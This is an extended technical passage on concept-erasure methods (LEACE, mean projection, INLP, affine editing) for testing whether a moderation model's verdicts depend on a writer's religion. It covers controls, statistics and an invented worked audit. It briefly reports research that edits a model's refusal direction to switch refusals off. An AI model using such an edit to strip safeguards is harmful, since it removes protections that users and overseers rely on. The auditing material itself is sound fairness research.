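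For each method, the average squared distance that a post moves is:

- 4 for INLP, which sends every post to (0, 0);
- 2 for mean projection, which deletes the first number;
- 1.5 for LEACE.

LEACE can alter hidden states less than mean projection does, even though mean projection moves each state to the nearest point at which its first number is zero. In the image of the lamp, the bead and the table, a shadow cast straight down falls on the nearest point of a level table. But a tester who only wants to lose the bead's height can tilt the table. The light still falls straight down, so beads on the same vertical line still share a shadow. If higher beads tend to hang further to the right, a table that rises to the right is closer to most of them. LEACE finds the best tilt. *MidSteer* (Gaintseva, Stepanov and colleagues, 2026) proves that removing the mean difference by ordinary projection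 is the same as LEACE when the hidden states are already centred and whitened, so in that case the best table is level.

Of all edits of the form *Ah* + *b* that achieve linear guardedness, LEACE's has the lowest mean squared distance between the original and edited states, though another edit might move a particular post's state less. LEACE's average remains the lowest however the tester weights the directions in the space, even with all the weight on one. So if the verdict margin is a linear function of the hidden state, no other guarding edit of this form changes it less in mean square. This makes LEACE a cautious choice for a test that counts changed verdicts.

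LEACE may remove information the rule needs, such as threats or repeated contact, because its formula has no term for that information and treats it like any other variation. Gaintseva and colleagues mention another method, SPLINCE, which instead uses the freedom in *A* to protect chosen information.

LEACE also works for features that are quantities rather than groups, such as a defendant's wealth in a sentencing test. For quantities, the guarantee covers linear predictors scored by squared error.

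### Using each case's own label

To edit a new post, the methods so far need only its hidden state. A tester who also knows the writer's religion can make a still smaller edit. The appendix to *LEACE* and a blog post, EleutherAI's *Oracle LEACE*, from the research group behind the method, give the formula:

*h′* = *h* − Cov(*h*, *Z*) Var(*Z*)⁻¹ (*Z* − mean of *Z*)

This method uses linear regression to predict each number in the hidden state from the religion label, rather than the other way around. It then subtracts the difference between each prediction and that number's overall mean. What remains has no linear relationship with the label. Subtracting less would leave some covariance with it.

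With two groups, the formula shifts each group towards the other until their means are equal. If the groups are the same size, each moves half the difference between the means. The post at (3, 1) belongs to the group with mean (1, 0), so it moves to (2, 1). The average squared change is 1, compared with 1.5 for LEACE. If 90% of the posts came from writers of one faith, those posts would move a tenth of the difference and the others would move nine tenths.

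Oracle LEACE closes the gap between the group means without removing any direction, so posts still vary along (1, 0) within each group. This preserves more of the model's information, but because the edit depends on the label, it can write the label into the hidden state in a form that linear predictors miss. Suppose one number in the hidden state is always a whole number, and its mean differs by 0.5 between the groups. Oracle LEACE moves the values down by 0.25 in the group with the higher mean and up by 0.25 in the other. The means now match, but every value in one group ends in .75 and every value in the other ends in .25. A nonlinear predictor that might have done poorly before the edit could now predict the faith from the decimals.

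In EleutherAI's preliminary experiments, neural networks trained from scratch on states edited in this way often predicted the feature better than networks trained on the original states. EleutherAI advises using the method on models that have already finished training, such as a tester's, because they have had no chance to adapt to the artefacts. Ordinary LEACE avoids the problem because it computes the edited state from the original state alone, so it cannot add information about the religion.

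Oracle LEACE is also limited by its reliance on labels. If a profile states no religion but the model has inferred one, the tester has to know which one, or oracle LEACE will shift the post's hidden state in the wrong direction. Ordinary LEACE avoids this problem because it acts on whatever the hidden state contains.

### Erasing at every layer

Erasing a feature such as religion at only one layer of a language model may not be enough. A later layer can combine the remaining nonlinear traces to make the feature linearly available again, and the verdict can then depend on it. *LEACE* introduced concept scrubbing, which erases the feature at every layer to prevent this.

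The tester fits LEACE to the first layer's hidden states, edits them, and passes the edited states to the next layer, repeating this through the last layer. The tester works in this order because editing one layer changes the hidden states at all later layers, so erasers fitted separately to the unedited model might not fully remove the feature when applied together. INLP is unsuitable for this procedure because, according to *LEACE*, applying it to several layers at once removes so much that the model's output turns to gibberish, which is why Amnesic Probing edited one layer at a time.

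The *LEACE* experiment removed information about parts of speech from seven models of the LLaMA and Pythia families, the largest with 30 billion parameters. It used about 4.2 million tokens (words or pieces of words) to fit the erasers and about as many to measure the effect. The score is the number of bits a model needs to encode each byte of text, so lower is better. LLaMA 7B scored 0.69 before erasure and 1.73 after. Removing random directions instead left the score at 0.69. For comparison, predicting each token only from how common it is gives a score of 2.90.

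The damage was far worse in some models. Pythia 12B went from 0.62 to 3.20, which is worse than its own frequency baseline of 2.66. A model uses parts of speech to predict almost every word, so a large effect is unsurprising, and erasing a writer's religion should do much less harm. But *LEACE* offers no evidence for this and calls for tests on much narrower concepts.

The score also depended on the eraser. LLaMA 7B's rose from 1.73 to 3.24 with spectral attribute removal, which for two groups is equivalent to mean projection. Both erasers removed the same linear information, so the increase comes from damage to other information. A tester who used only this cruder eraser would have overestimated how much the model depends on parts of speech, and could make the same mistake about religion.

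LEACE is a tilted projection, so it can make a hidden state longer, which an ordinary projection never does. In the two-number example, LEACE moves a post at (0, 4) to (2, 4), further from the centre. When a tester applies LEACE many times in a row, this growth can build up. At certain layers of some models, it continued until the outputs were no longer valid numbers. The remedy is to blend LEACE's matrix with that of the ordinary projection, in whatever proportion returns the total variance to its original level. Both matrices remove the mean difference, so any blend of them does too.

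Getting labels is a practical obstacle to erasure in language models. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, point out that older erasure methods were mostly designed for models that summarise a text in a single vector. Models that generate text have a hidden state for every token, and labels for each token often don't exist. A tester can label every token in a post with the writer's religion. But each state reflects only the text up to that point, so states before the first hint of the writer's religion contain no information about it. Including them dilutes the difference between the groups.

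### Why zero can be the wrong target

The example began by centring the hidden states. A real model does not centre them, and this affects where a projection puts them. Suppose the average hidden state is (10, 4) instead of (0, 0), so the post at (3, 1) is really at (13, 5). Mean projection without centring sets the first number to zero and moves the post to (0, 5). Among real posts, that number averages 10 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so zero is about seven standard deviations below the average. The layers after the edit were trained on states whose first number is near 10, and may produce nonsense when they receive one so far outside that range.

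In *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024) studied the direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. When they set the projection on that direction to zero in Hermes Eagle RWKV v5, the model produced a string of digits and word fragments. They argue that researchers had no good reason to treat zero as the point at which a concept is absent. Hidden states often lie far from zero, and a model's usual level of a behaviour is rarely "none".

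Their solution, affine concept editing, moves the projection to a chosen reference value:

*h′* = *h* − (*u* · *h* − *b*) *u*

*u* is the concept's direction, scaled to length one, and *b* is the value every state is given along that direction. With *b* = 0, this is ordinary projection. In the example, setting *b* to 10 moves the post to (10, 5), which is similar to the states the later layers normally receive. LEACE doesn't need this adjustment because its formula subtracts the mean *μ* before projecting, which leaves the average state unchanged.

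Marshall and colleagues set *b* to the average of the prompts that the model does not refuse, because they wanted a setting that turns refusal off. A writer's religion has no "off" position, and choosing one faith's average would treat that faith as the norm. Karvonen and Marks, who removed race and gender from models that screen job applicants, use the midpoint between the two groups instead:

*b* = ½ (*u* · *μ*₁ + *u* · *μ*₂)

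The choice of target can change verdicts. Suppose the earlier two posts, one taken down with a margin of 0.4 and the other left up with a margin of −0.8, are each typical of their writer's faith. Moving both to the midpoint gives each a margin of −0.2, so both stay up, whereas moving both to the first writer's position gives each a margin of 0.4, so both come down. Either edit removes the difference between the faiths, but the target determines whether the model seems to become more lenient or stricter. A tester should therefore fix the target before seeing any results.

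Karvonen and Marks apply the edit at every layer and every token. For each layer, they average each group's hidden states over all token positions and subtract one average from the other. They then divide each number in the result by its standard deviation and scale the result to length one. They call the division whitening, although it adjusts only for the spread of each number, while LEACE also adjusts for correlations between numbers. They first tried setting the projection to zero, which worked on Gemma-2 27B and Mistral Small 24B but left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers. They suggest this may be because Gemma-3's hidden states are exceptionally large. Setting the projection to the midpoint instead solved the problem, and the division helped limit the loss of general ability.

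However, the division voids the method's guarantee. Suppose the group means differ by (2, 2), and the two numbers have standard deviations of 1 and 2. After the division, the direction is (2, 1) instead of (1, 1). Projecting out this direction leaves a mean difference of (−0.4, 0.8), so by the theorem a linear predictor can still detect the groups. A tester who uses this version should train a new probe on the edited states to see how much of the feature is left.

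### Choosing a method

The guarantees in the table hold exactly for the data used to fit the eraser and approximately for new cases of the same kind. In the table, *k* is the number of groups.

| Method | Data needed | Directions removed | Guarantee | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | Labelled states, with some held out to decide when to stop | Up to *k* per round (one if *k* = 2), often over many rounds | None in advance; stops when the latest classifier does no better than guessing | A new classifier every round |
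| R-LACE | Labelled states | A number that the tester sets | Exact for squared error; otherwise depends on the search | Gradient-based search, about 100 times slower than LEACE |
| Mean projection | Enough labelled states to estimate each group's mean | *k* − 1 | Linear guardedness | One pass through the data |
| LEACE | Enough labelled states to estimate the full covariance matrix | At most *k* − 1 | Linear guardedness with the smallest mean squared change | One pass and a matrix calculation |
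| Oracle LEACE | Labelled states, and the label of every case to be edited | None; shifts each group | Linear guardedness with a smaller change than LEACE, but possible nonlinear traces | One pass |
| Concept scrubbing | Labelled states from every layer | At most *k* − 1 per layer | Linear guardedness at each layer | One fit per layer; up to 500 GB of storage in the *LEACE* experiments, or repeated runs of the model |
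| Affine concept editing | Prompts from two contrasting groups | One per layer edited | Linear guardedness if *u* is the plain mean difference; none after rescaling | One pass |

For most of these methods, the edit adds little to the computation needed to run the model. Gaintseva and colleagues note that a tester can sometimes build a fixed edit into the model's weights, so the edited model runs as fast as the original.

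The choice between LEACE and mean projection often depends on the amount of labelled data. For hidden states of 4,096 numbers, the covariance matrix has more than eight million distinct entries, and 1,100 posts are too few to estimate them. The hidden states from those posts vary in at most 1,099 directions, so LEACE would have to whiten the space with no information about the other 2,997. Mean projection needs only the group means and is safer with a sample of that size, provided the tester centres the states first or uses the midpoint as the target. With hundreds of thousands of labelled states, LEACE is better because it disturbs the model less.

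An audit built on text swaps can use oracle LEACE, since the tester wrote the religion into each profile and knows every label. An audit of real users, whose religion the model may have inferred from a mention of a choir or a festival, needs ordinary LEACE or mean projection. Concept scrubbing is worth the extra work when editing one layer leaves the verdicts unchanged and the tester suspects that later layers have recovered the religion. INLP is now mainly useful for repeating older experiments, because it can remove hundreds of directions, which makes a changed verdict weak evidence that the religion was responsible.

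## Running the test and its controls

Once the tester has chosen the cases and a removal method, the model decides each case twice, with and without the edit. The edited run requires access to the model's internals. The developer has this access and can give it to an auditor, and anyone can have it if the developer has published the model's weights. An outsider who can only send text to the model can't run the test and has to rely on text swaps.

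### The procedure

1. Record the unedited model's verdict and verdict margin for every test post. Keep the instructions and settings the same in all later runs.
2. Confirm that a linear probe can read the writer's religion from the hidden states of posts it has not seen. It has to do better than always guessing the commonest faith. If no layer passes, a linear eraser has nothing to remove and the test ends here.
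3. Fit the eraser on labelled posts that are not among the test posts.
4. Choose the layers and word positions to edit, before seeing any edited verdicts on the test posts.
5. Confirm on new posts that a probe can no longer read the religion from the edited hidden states.
6. Put the edited states back into the model and have it decide the test posts again.
7. Compare the two sets of verdicts. Then repeat step 6 with control edits, which show how much of the change has nothing to do with religion.

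The verdict may depend more on another layer than on the one where the probe is most accurate. In the *LEACE* repeat of the Amnesic Probing experiment on BERT, erasing parts of speech did the most damage at layer 11, although probes identified parts of speech best at earlier layers. A tester can choose which layer to edit by trying every layer on a set of practice posts, then keep that choice for the test posts. It would be a mistake to try 32 layers on the test posts and report the largest effect, because one layer may show a sizeable change by chance.

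Which word positions the tester edits matters because each layer can copy information from one position to another. The model computes its verdict from the final position, but the writer's profile comes earlier. If the tester edits only the final position, the next layer can copy the writer's religion from the profile again. Editing every position from the first hint of religion onwards is safer. The tester should also fit the eraser on positions like those it will edit. Elazar and colleagues fitted their projections on ordinary words, so they did not edit the special markers that BERT adds to a text.

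### Checking that the feature has gone

A common check is to train a probe on the edited states and see whether it beats chance. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of erasure in image models, points out that this proves nothing if the probe is trained on the same data used to fit the eraser. After LEACE, the best linear probe on that data must give every case the same score, even if the eraser failed on all cases outside that data.

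On new posts the group means will still differ slightly, because the eraser relies on estimates. He and colleagues show that when the feature has left a strong trace, the squared difference that remains in whitened space scales with *d*/*n*, where *d* is the number of values in each hidden state and *n* is the number of cases used to fit the eraser. Fitting the eraser on 40,000 posts instead of 4,000 would therefore cut the remaining squared difference to about a tenth.

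He and colleagues use separate parts of their data to fit the eraser, train the probes that check for remaining traces of the erased concept, and score those probes. They keep all the images of one person in the same part. In the harassment test, all the posts by one writer should likewise stay together, because a probe that had learned to recognise the writer's style might otherwise appear to detect his religion.

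The probes in step 5 must also be trained on edited states. A probe trained on unedited states relies on where religion was encoded before the edit, so it may fail when a new probe would succeed. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Study of an Astronomy Foundation Model* (2026) reports a check with a retrained probe. Before erasure, a linear probe explained 90% of the variation in a measure of how spread out an object is. A new probe, trained after LEACE had removed that information, explained essentially none of the variation on held-out data. He and colleagues also train a small neural network, which can detect nonlinear traces that a linear probe misses.

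Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024), in *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, reach a less favourable view of erasure. They ask how close an edit brings a probe to giving every value of the feature the same probability. For two groups, their score, which they call completeness, is:

completeness = 1 − |2*p* − 1|

Here *p* is the probability the probe gives one of the groups. The score is 1 when *p* is 50% and 0.2 when *p* is 90%. Canby and colleagues edited BERT's representation of whether a sentence's subject was singular or plural. In the last layer, at the settings that best balanced completeness against side effects, INLP averaged 0.33 and R-LACE 0.30. A method that pushes the representation towards the opposite value, so that a singular subject looks plural, scored 1.00 on the version of the measure for such edits.

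These low scores don't prove that the information survived. The formula measures the probe's confidence, not its accuracy, so a probe that guesses at random with high confidence also scores low. Canby and colleagues suggest that the result may arise because they trained their probes only on unedited states, and no English sentence has a subject without grammatical number. The problem may be milder for religion, because many real profiles don't mention one, and a tester can compare the edited states with the states for those profiles.

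Pushing is still a useful addition to erasure. The tester moves a post's hidden state from its own group's mean to the other group's, as an internal counterpart to a text swap, and can then check whether the verdicts agree. Barez and colleagues draw a similar distinction between amnesic probing, which tests whether removing information changes behaviour, and activation patching, which tests whether the information is enough to produce the behaviour.

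### What to measure

The flip rate is the share of test posts whose verdict changes after an edit. It is easy to understand, but it doesn't show which way the verdicts changed or which writers were affected.

The mean change in margin is the average of the margin after the edit minus the margin before it. A positive value means the model has become stricter. This measure picks up effects that leave the verdict unchanged, which the flip rate misses. The tester should calculate it separately for each group, because opposite changes cancel out. In the earlier example, moving two posts to the midpoint changed one margin by −0.6 and the other by +0.6, so the average change was zero.

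The group gap compares how often the model removes posts by writers of two faiths:

gap = share removed among writers of the first faith − share removed among writers of the second

Matched pairs, in which every post appears once under each faith, ensure that the gap isn't caused by one group writing worse posts. The test's main result is the gap before the edit minus the gap after it.

The gap matters most because an edit can change many verdicts without revealing any unequal treatment. Suppose an edit lowers every post's margin by 0.3, so that posts with margins between 0 and 0.3 now stay up. If 15% of each group's posts were in that range, the flip rate is 15% but the gap is unchanged. The model has become more lenient with both groups, perhaps because the edit degraded its information about threats, and this is not evidence that it had treated one faith worse than the other.

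But the gap can miss unequal treatment that varies from post to post. A model might be harsher on Catholics in arguments about cooking and harsher on Sikhs in arguments about politics, so that the overall gap is zero before and after erasure. The flip rate would still be higher after erasure than after a random edit, and splitting the gap by kind of post would show the two opposite biases.

### Amnesic probing on BERT

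The test and two of its controls come from Elazar and colleagues' work on amnesic probing. They erased grammatical features from BERT, whose task was to predict the word at a given position. In their main experiment, the input included that word, so BERT was right 94.12% of the time before the erasure. They used INLP to edit BERT's final hidden states, each of which has 768 numbers.

Erasing information about coarse parts of speech, such as noun and verb, cut BERT's word-prediction accuracy to 61.92%. INLP removed 264 directions to do this, and removing that many might lower accuracy whatever information they held. Elazar and colleagues therefore removed 264 random directions as a control, which left accuracy at 89.65%. They took the difference of almost 28 points as evidence that BERT used parts of speech to predict words.

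Phrase boundaries gave a different result. A probe could tell whether a word began a phrase with 85.12% accuracy, against 59.25% for always giving the more common answer. But BERT's accuracy was 94.00% before erasure, 94.21% after erasing this information, and 94.32% after erasing information about where phrases end. BERT's last layer encoded phrase boundaries, but its accuracy did not depend on them. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) reports a similar result in Pythia-70M, a very small language model. Projecting out the direction a probe used to recognise memorised text at one layer cut the probe's signal there from 0.643 to 0.161, but the model still recited the text.

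Elazar and colleagues also ran the experiment with the word hidden, as it is during BERT's training. Accuracy was 57.71% before erasure. It fell to 56.89% when they erased information about where phrases begin, and to 56.19% when they erased information about where phrases end. Both drops were slightly larger than those from random removal. So whether a model uses a feature can depend on how people run it, and a tester should give the moderation model the same instructions and layout that the platform uses.

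The damage was also uneven. With the word hidden, erasing coarse part-of-speech information cut accuracy on determiners, such as "the", from 82% to 17%, but accuracy on nouns only from 43% to 34%. An audit could likewise find a modest overall flip rate even if erasure had a large effect on one kind of post, such as posts involving repeated contact.

### When random removal does more damage

*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated three of the BERT experiments with INLP and two newer methods. The features were dependency relations (a word's grammatical role, such as subject), fine-grained parts of speech and coarse parts of speech. Before any edits, BERT was right 94.1% of the time. In each cell of the table, the first figure is BERT's accuracy after erasing the feature with that method, and the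 second is its accuracy after removing the same number of random directions.

| Method | Dependency relations | Fine-grained parts of speech | Coarse parts of speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP | 8.7% / 4.7% | 14.6% / 4.9% | 73.0% / 90.2% |
| Mean projection | 79.5% / 94.0% | 65.4% / 93.9% | 86.9% / 94.1% |
| LEACE | 86.8% / 93.7% | 71.0% / 94.0% | 90.2% / 94.0% |

An eraser passes the control if it does more damage than random removal. INLP failed for two of the three features, so its results for those two are not evidence that BERT used them. Mean projection and LEACE passed every time.

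INLP may have failed partly because of how the control counted directions. To match INLP's edits, Dobrzeniecka and colleagues removed 779 random directions for dependency relations and 765 for fine-grained parts of speech. A BERT hidden state has only 768 numbers, so these random edits must have destroyed nearly everything in it. INLP's own directions evidently overlap, since removing 738 of them in the version with hidden words reduced the number of independent dimensions by only 425. The random edits were therefore probably larger than INLP's. Counting independent directions would give a closer match. Even so, once INLP had erased either feature, BERT got fewer than one word in six right, which is far too much damage to attribute to the loss of a single feature.

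The study is also limited to one old model, and most of its figures come from single runs. It did not reproduce one of Elazar and colleagues' results. In the original experiment, INLP passed the control for fine-grained parts of speech, with accuracy at 12.31% after erasure and 56.47% after random removal. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference to random factors in INLP, such as the starting weights of its classifiers.

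### Making the random control strong enough

The control was easier to beat for mean projection and LEACE. They removed at most 45 directions, and removing that many random ones left BERT's accuracy at about 94%. For a religion test that compares two faiths, the control would remove a single random direction. In a hidden state of 4,096 numbers, one random direction holds on average 1/4,096 of the squared length, so removing it changes almost nothing. An eraser could have a larger effect than this control just by removing a direction that the model uses for any purpose.

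*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which removed a set of directions from a model during training, acknowledges that the random directions in its control carried much less of the signal than the real ones, though they matched in number and in the layers edited. The control also used only one random draw, so it could not show how much the effect of random removal varies.

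A stronger control draws many random directions from those along which the posts vary about as much as along the erased one. *SteerCheck* (2026) offers two designs of this kind for activation steering, in which researchers add a direction to hidden states instead of removing one. One picks random directions within the eight dimensions where the states vary most. The other uses matched pairs. The ordinary mean difference is the average, over all pairs, of one version's hidden state minus the other's. The control multiplies each pair's difference by +1 or −1 at random before averaging:

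*v* = (1/*n*) (±*d*₁ ± *d*₂ … ± *dₙ*)

Here *d*₁ to *dₙ* are the differences for the *n* pairs. The random signs are meant to cancel what the pairs have in common, which is the religion, and to preserve everything else about how the tester built the direction, but the cancellation is seldom exact. If all the pairs differ in almost the same way, the remainder is short but still points along the religion direction. Projection removes a direction entirely, however short the vector that defines it, so the control would have as much effect as the real edit, and the tester would wrongly dismiss the result. The tester can guard against this by measuring the angle between each control direction and the erased one.

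The number of draws limits what the comparison can prove. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), the results hardly changed across five random draws. But an eraser that is no better than a random one would still beat all five by luck one time in six. With 99 draws, that chance falls to one in a hundred.

### Giving the feature back

The restoration control tests whether losing the feature is enough to explain the change. Elazar and colleagues attached a short vector encoding the word's true label to each edited hidden state, then retrained the layer that predicts the word. If accuracy recovers, supplying the label is enough for the model to make up for the damage. If it doesn't, the eraser also removed something that the label cannot replace.

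After erasing coarse parts of speech, restoring the labels brought accuracy up to 97.26%, above the unedited model's 94.12%. Retraining explains the gain, since accuracy also rose by three or four points when Elazar and colleagues attached the labels and retrained without erasing anything. The recovered accuracy should therefore be compared with 97% or 98%. Restoring fine-grained parts of speech brought accuracy to 92.68%, well short of that target though close to the unedited model, and restoring dependency relations brought it only to 73.78%. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues got between 96.6% and 96.8% for all three features with mean projection and LEACE, while INLP again left dependency relations lower, at 87.06%.

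Retraining is awkward in an audit because the platform doesn't use the retrained model. A tester can avoid it when the eraser sets every state to the midpoint along one direction. After the erasure, the tester moves each state along that direction to the average for its writer's faith. This restores the average difference between faiths, but not the differences among writers of the same faith. If the original verdicts return, losing the difference between faiths accounts for the change in verdicts. If they don't, the direction also carried something else that the model was using. Restoring everything the eraser removed would prove nothing, because it would undo the edit.

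This version cannot tell religion from something that went along with it in the posts used to fit the eraser, such as threats.

### Repeated runs and clear cases

Repeated runs on identical text measure how often verdicts change without any edit. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) put 500 hard legal questions to several commercial models, 20 times each with identical text. At temperature 0, the share of questions on which a model did not always favour the same party ranged from 10.6% for Claude 3.5 to 50.4% for Gemini 1.5. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models that judged other models' answers had flip rates of 2.8% and 7.9% at temperature 0. Rounding differences and the way providers process several requests together probably cause these changes.

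A model's output can still vary between runs on one's own machine. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) tested Llama 3.1 8B, whose weights are public, set to always pick the most likely next word. Across five runs, the model gave exactly the same text for only 73.4% of prompts. Different texts can still contain the same verdict, but verdicts on borderline posts are the most likely to change.

The tester should therefore repeat the unedited run several times and treat its flip rate as the minimum to expect from any edit. Reading margins directly from the model's scores, with the same hardware and the same grouping of posts each time, should reduce the noise. If another model classifies the answers as "remove" or "keep", its mistakes add to the flip rate. *The Instability of Safety* traced at least nine of one model's 81 changed answers to the classifying model.

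The clear cases show whether an edit has done wider damage. They should include both posts that any moderator would keep and posts that any moderator would remove. A handful is not enough, since even if no verdict changes among 100 of them, the true rate of verdict changes could still be as high as about 3%. Their margins are also useful to compare with those of borderline posts, because if religion adds a fixed amount to the margin, erasing religion should shift clear and borderline posts of the same group by similar amounts.

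### An invented audit

The following invented audit shows how the measures and controls fit together. An auditor has 200 borderline posts, each in two versions that differ only in whether the writer's profile gives faith A or faith B. The auditor erases the writer's religion by mean projection at one layer, with the midpoint as the target. On other posts, a newly trained probe then identifies the faith 51% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The random control uses 99 directions along which the posts vary about as much as along the erased one, and the table gives its average results.

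| | Removed, faith A | Removed, faith B | Gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 58% | 46% | 12 points | |
| After erasure | 52% | 51% | 1 point | 9% |
| After random removal | 57% | 46% | 11 points | 4% |

Erasure closed almost all of the gap, while random removal barely changed it. The model removed about 52% of all versions both before and after erasure, so it did not become stricter or more lenient overall. Erasure flipped 36 of the 400 verdicts (9%), but random removal flipped 16, so the auditor can't attribute all 36 to religion.

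To find out whether luck in the choice of posts could explain these results, the auditor analyses pairs and not 400 separate verdicts, because the two versions of a post are almost identical. The pairs divide as follows:

| Verdicts on the pair | Unedited | After erasure |
|---|---|---|
| Both versions removed | 82 | 89 |
| Only the faith A version removed | 34 | 15 |
| Only the faith B version removed | 10 | 13 |
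| Both versions kept | 74 | 83 |

Pairs with the same verdict on both versions contribute nothing to the gap. In the unedited run, 44 pairs received different verdicts, and they went against faith A by 34 to 10. If religion made no difference, each of these pairs would be as likely to go one way as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of a split at least this uneven is:

*p* = 2 × [C(44, 0) + C(44, 1) + … + C(44, 10)] / 2⁴⁴ ≈ 0.0004

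C(44, *j*) is the number of ways to choose *j* pairs out of 44. This calculation is the exact McNemar test. It shows that the gap in the unedited run is unlikely to be luck, but it doesn't test the effect of erasure.

The auditor tests the fall in the gap using the pairs in which erasure changed a verdict. Suppose the 36 changed verdicts fall in 36 different pairs. In 29 of these, the change favoured faith A, because the model now either kept the faith A version or removed the faith B version. In the other seven, the change favoured faith B. The difference of 22 pairs out of 200 is the 11-point fall in the gap. The same coin-toss calculation, for a split of 29 to 7, gives *p* ≈ 0.0003. A 95% confidence interval for the fall runs from about 5 to 17 points.

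The auditor has to test whether the edit changed the gap. A McNemar test on the edited verdicts alone, where the split is 15 to 13, gives a *p* of 0.85. This doesn't show that the bias has gone, because a result can cross the threshold for significance without changing much. The remaining gap of one point has a confidence interval from about −4 to 6 points, so the auditor can't claim that it is zero.

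The choice of random directions is a separate source of chance variation. If none of the 99 narrowed the gap by more than 4 points, the real edit ranks first out of 100, which gives *p* = 0.01. All these calculations treat the 200 posts as independent. If some of them came from the same writer, the auditor should calculate the intervals by resampling writers rather than individual posts. In *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, resampling whole groups of related items widened the intervals by a factor of up to 1.3.

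The other controls raise no concerns. Repeating the unedited run changes two of 400 verdicts, and erasure changes no verdicts in 100 clear cases. Moving each state back to the average for its writer's faith restores an 11-point gap.

The auditor may report that on these borderline posts, the model removed the faith A version 12 percentage points more often than the faith B version. The auditor may add that erasing linearly readable information about the writer's faith at the chosen layer reduced the gap by 11 points, while random edits of similar size reduced it by 1 point.

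Random edits and repeated runs also change some verdicts, so the audit doesn't show that religion decides 9% of them. The audit also doesn't show how large the gap is in ordinary moderation, where most posts are clear cases. The auditor can't yet report that the model relied on religion alone, because the erased direction may have carried information the model is supposed to use under the harassment rule.

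## Whether removal damages information the rule needs

An eraser removes whatever separates one faith's posts from another's in the data used to fit it. If threats are more common in one group's posts, the eraser also removes some of the information about threats that the model needs to apply the harassment rule. Verdicts may then change even if the model never used the writer's religion.

The size of the problem depends on β, the association between the relevant and irrelevant features. β is the share of posts with a threat in one group minus the share in the other.

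### How the two features get mixed

A simple example is a hypothetical model whose hidden states have only two numbers. The average of the first depends only on whether the post contains a threat, and is 2 with a threat and 0 without one. The average of the second depends only on the writer's religion, and is 1 for faith A and 0 for faith B. Individual posts vary around these averages with a standard deviation of 1.

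The posts used to fit the eraser are split equally between faith A and faith B. Threats appear in 75% of faith A's posts and 25% of faith B's, so β is 0.5. This difference might come from which posts users report rather than from how the writers behave. The average hidden state is (1.5, 1) for faith A and (0.5, 0) for faith B. These averages differ by (1, 1), the direction that mean projection removes. Both numbers contribute equally to this direction, although only the second relates to religion.

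He and colleagues separate the two contributions with a standard identity, the law of total covariance. If *Z* is 1 for faith A and 0 for faith B, then:

Cov(*h*, *Z*) = [(1 − *q*) *c*₀ + *q* *c*₁] + *q*(1 − *q*)(*ρ*₁ − *ρ*₀)(*m*₁ − *m*₀)

Here *q* is the share of posts with a threat. The covariance between hidden states and religion is *c*₁ among posts with a threat and *c*₀ among posts without one, so the square brackets contain the signal about religion among posts with the same value of R. The other term comes from the association between religion and R. Faith A's shares of the posts with and without a threat are *ρ*₁ and *ρ*₀, and the mean hidden states of those two sets of posts are *m*₁ and *m*₀. This term is large when threats are much more common in one group and also change the hidden state a lot. It is zero when threats are equally common in both groups.

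In the example, the part in brackets is about (0, 0.19) and the other term is about (0.25, 0.06). They add up to (0.25, 0.25), a quarter of the difference between the group means. Mean projection and LEACE both use this total, so neither can separate out the part that came from threats.

### A rule-abiding decider that fails the test

If this model decides posts by the first number alone, removing a post whenever that number is above 1, it follows the rule. Its score averages 2 for posts with a threat and 0 for posts without one, and does not depend on the writer's faith.

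A tester who doesn't know this uses EleutherAI's oracle LEACE to erase religion. The method lowers every score in faith A by 0.5 and raises every score in faith B by 0.5, which makes the group means equal.

The edit doesn't change the verdicts in clear cases. A post by a faith A writer that scored 3 now scores 2.5 and still comes down. But suppose two equally threatening posts, one from each faith, both scored 1.2, and the model took both down. After the edit, the faith A post scores 0.7 and stays up, while the faith B post scores 1.7 and comes down. If both posts had scored 0.8, both would have stayed up before the edit, but now the one from faith B comes down.

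If the scores follow a normal distribution, the edit changes 13.5% of all verdicts. The model originally removed 67.1% of faith A's posts and 32.9% of faith B's. After the edit it removes 53.5% and 46.5%. The original gap came entirely from threats, and the edit created the unequal treatment that the test is meant to find. A tester who saw only the removal rates would report that erasing religion had cut the gap from 34 percentage points to 7, and would probably conclude that the model was biased. The restoration control would not reveal this error, because moving each group back to its old average restores every verdict.

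Matched pairs would reveal this mistake, because they show no gap before the edit and a 24-point gap against faith B after it. An audit of real users has no such pairs, so it is more vulnerable to the mistake.

### Why an eraser cannot meet both demands

A better eraser would not have solved the problem if it still aimed to hide religion across all posts. A proof by He and colleagues shows that when the relevant feature R and the irrelevant feature Z are associated, no edit to the hidden states can keep a linear signal for R while hiding Z from linear classifiers both across all cases and among cases with the same R.

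The proof is short. Take any linear score of the edited states, and assume that it treats like posts alike on average. It then has one mean, *g*₁, for posts with a threat and another, *g*₀, for posts without, and neither depends on faith. Since faith A's posts contain more threats, the average scores of the two faiths differ by:

β · (*g*₁ − *g*₀)

Guarding religion overall requires this difference to be zero. Because β is not zero, *g*₁ must equal *g*₀, so the score no longer distinguishes posts with threats from posts without them.

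In the example, the difference is 0.5 × 2 = 1. An eraser can bring it to zero by removing the signal about threats. Otherwise it has to treat posts that are alike differently, either by shifting one faith's scores relative to the other's, as oracle LEACE did, or by making a threat count for less when the writer belongs to faith A.

Research on fair classification contains the same conflict. Demographic parity requires equal average outcomes across groups. Equalized odds requires equal average outcomes across groups among people who are alike in the trait the classifier is meant to predict. When that trait is more common in one group, an informative classifier can't satisfy both standards.

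The second standard is the right one for a test of rule-following. Hart's precept is about like cases, and under the harassment rule a post with a threat is not like a post without one. So the edit should remove the differences between faiths that remain among posts alike in R, and keep the differences that threats produce.

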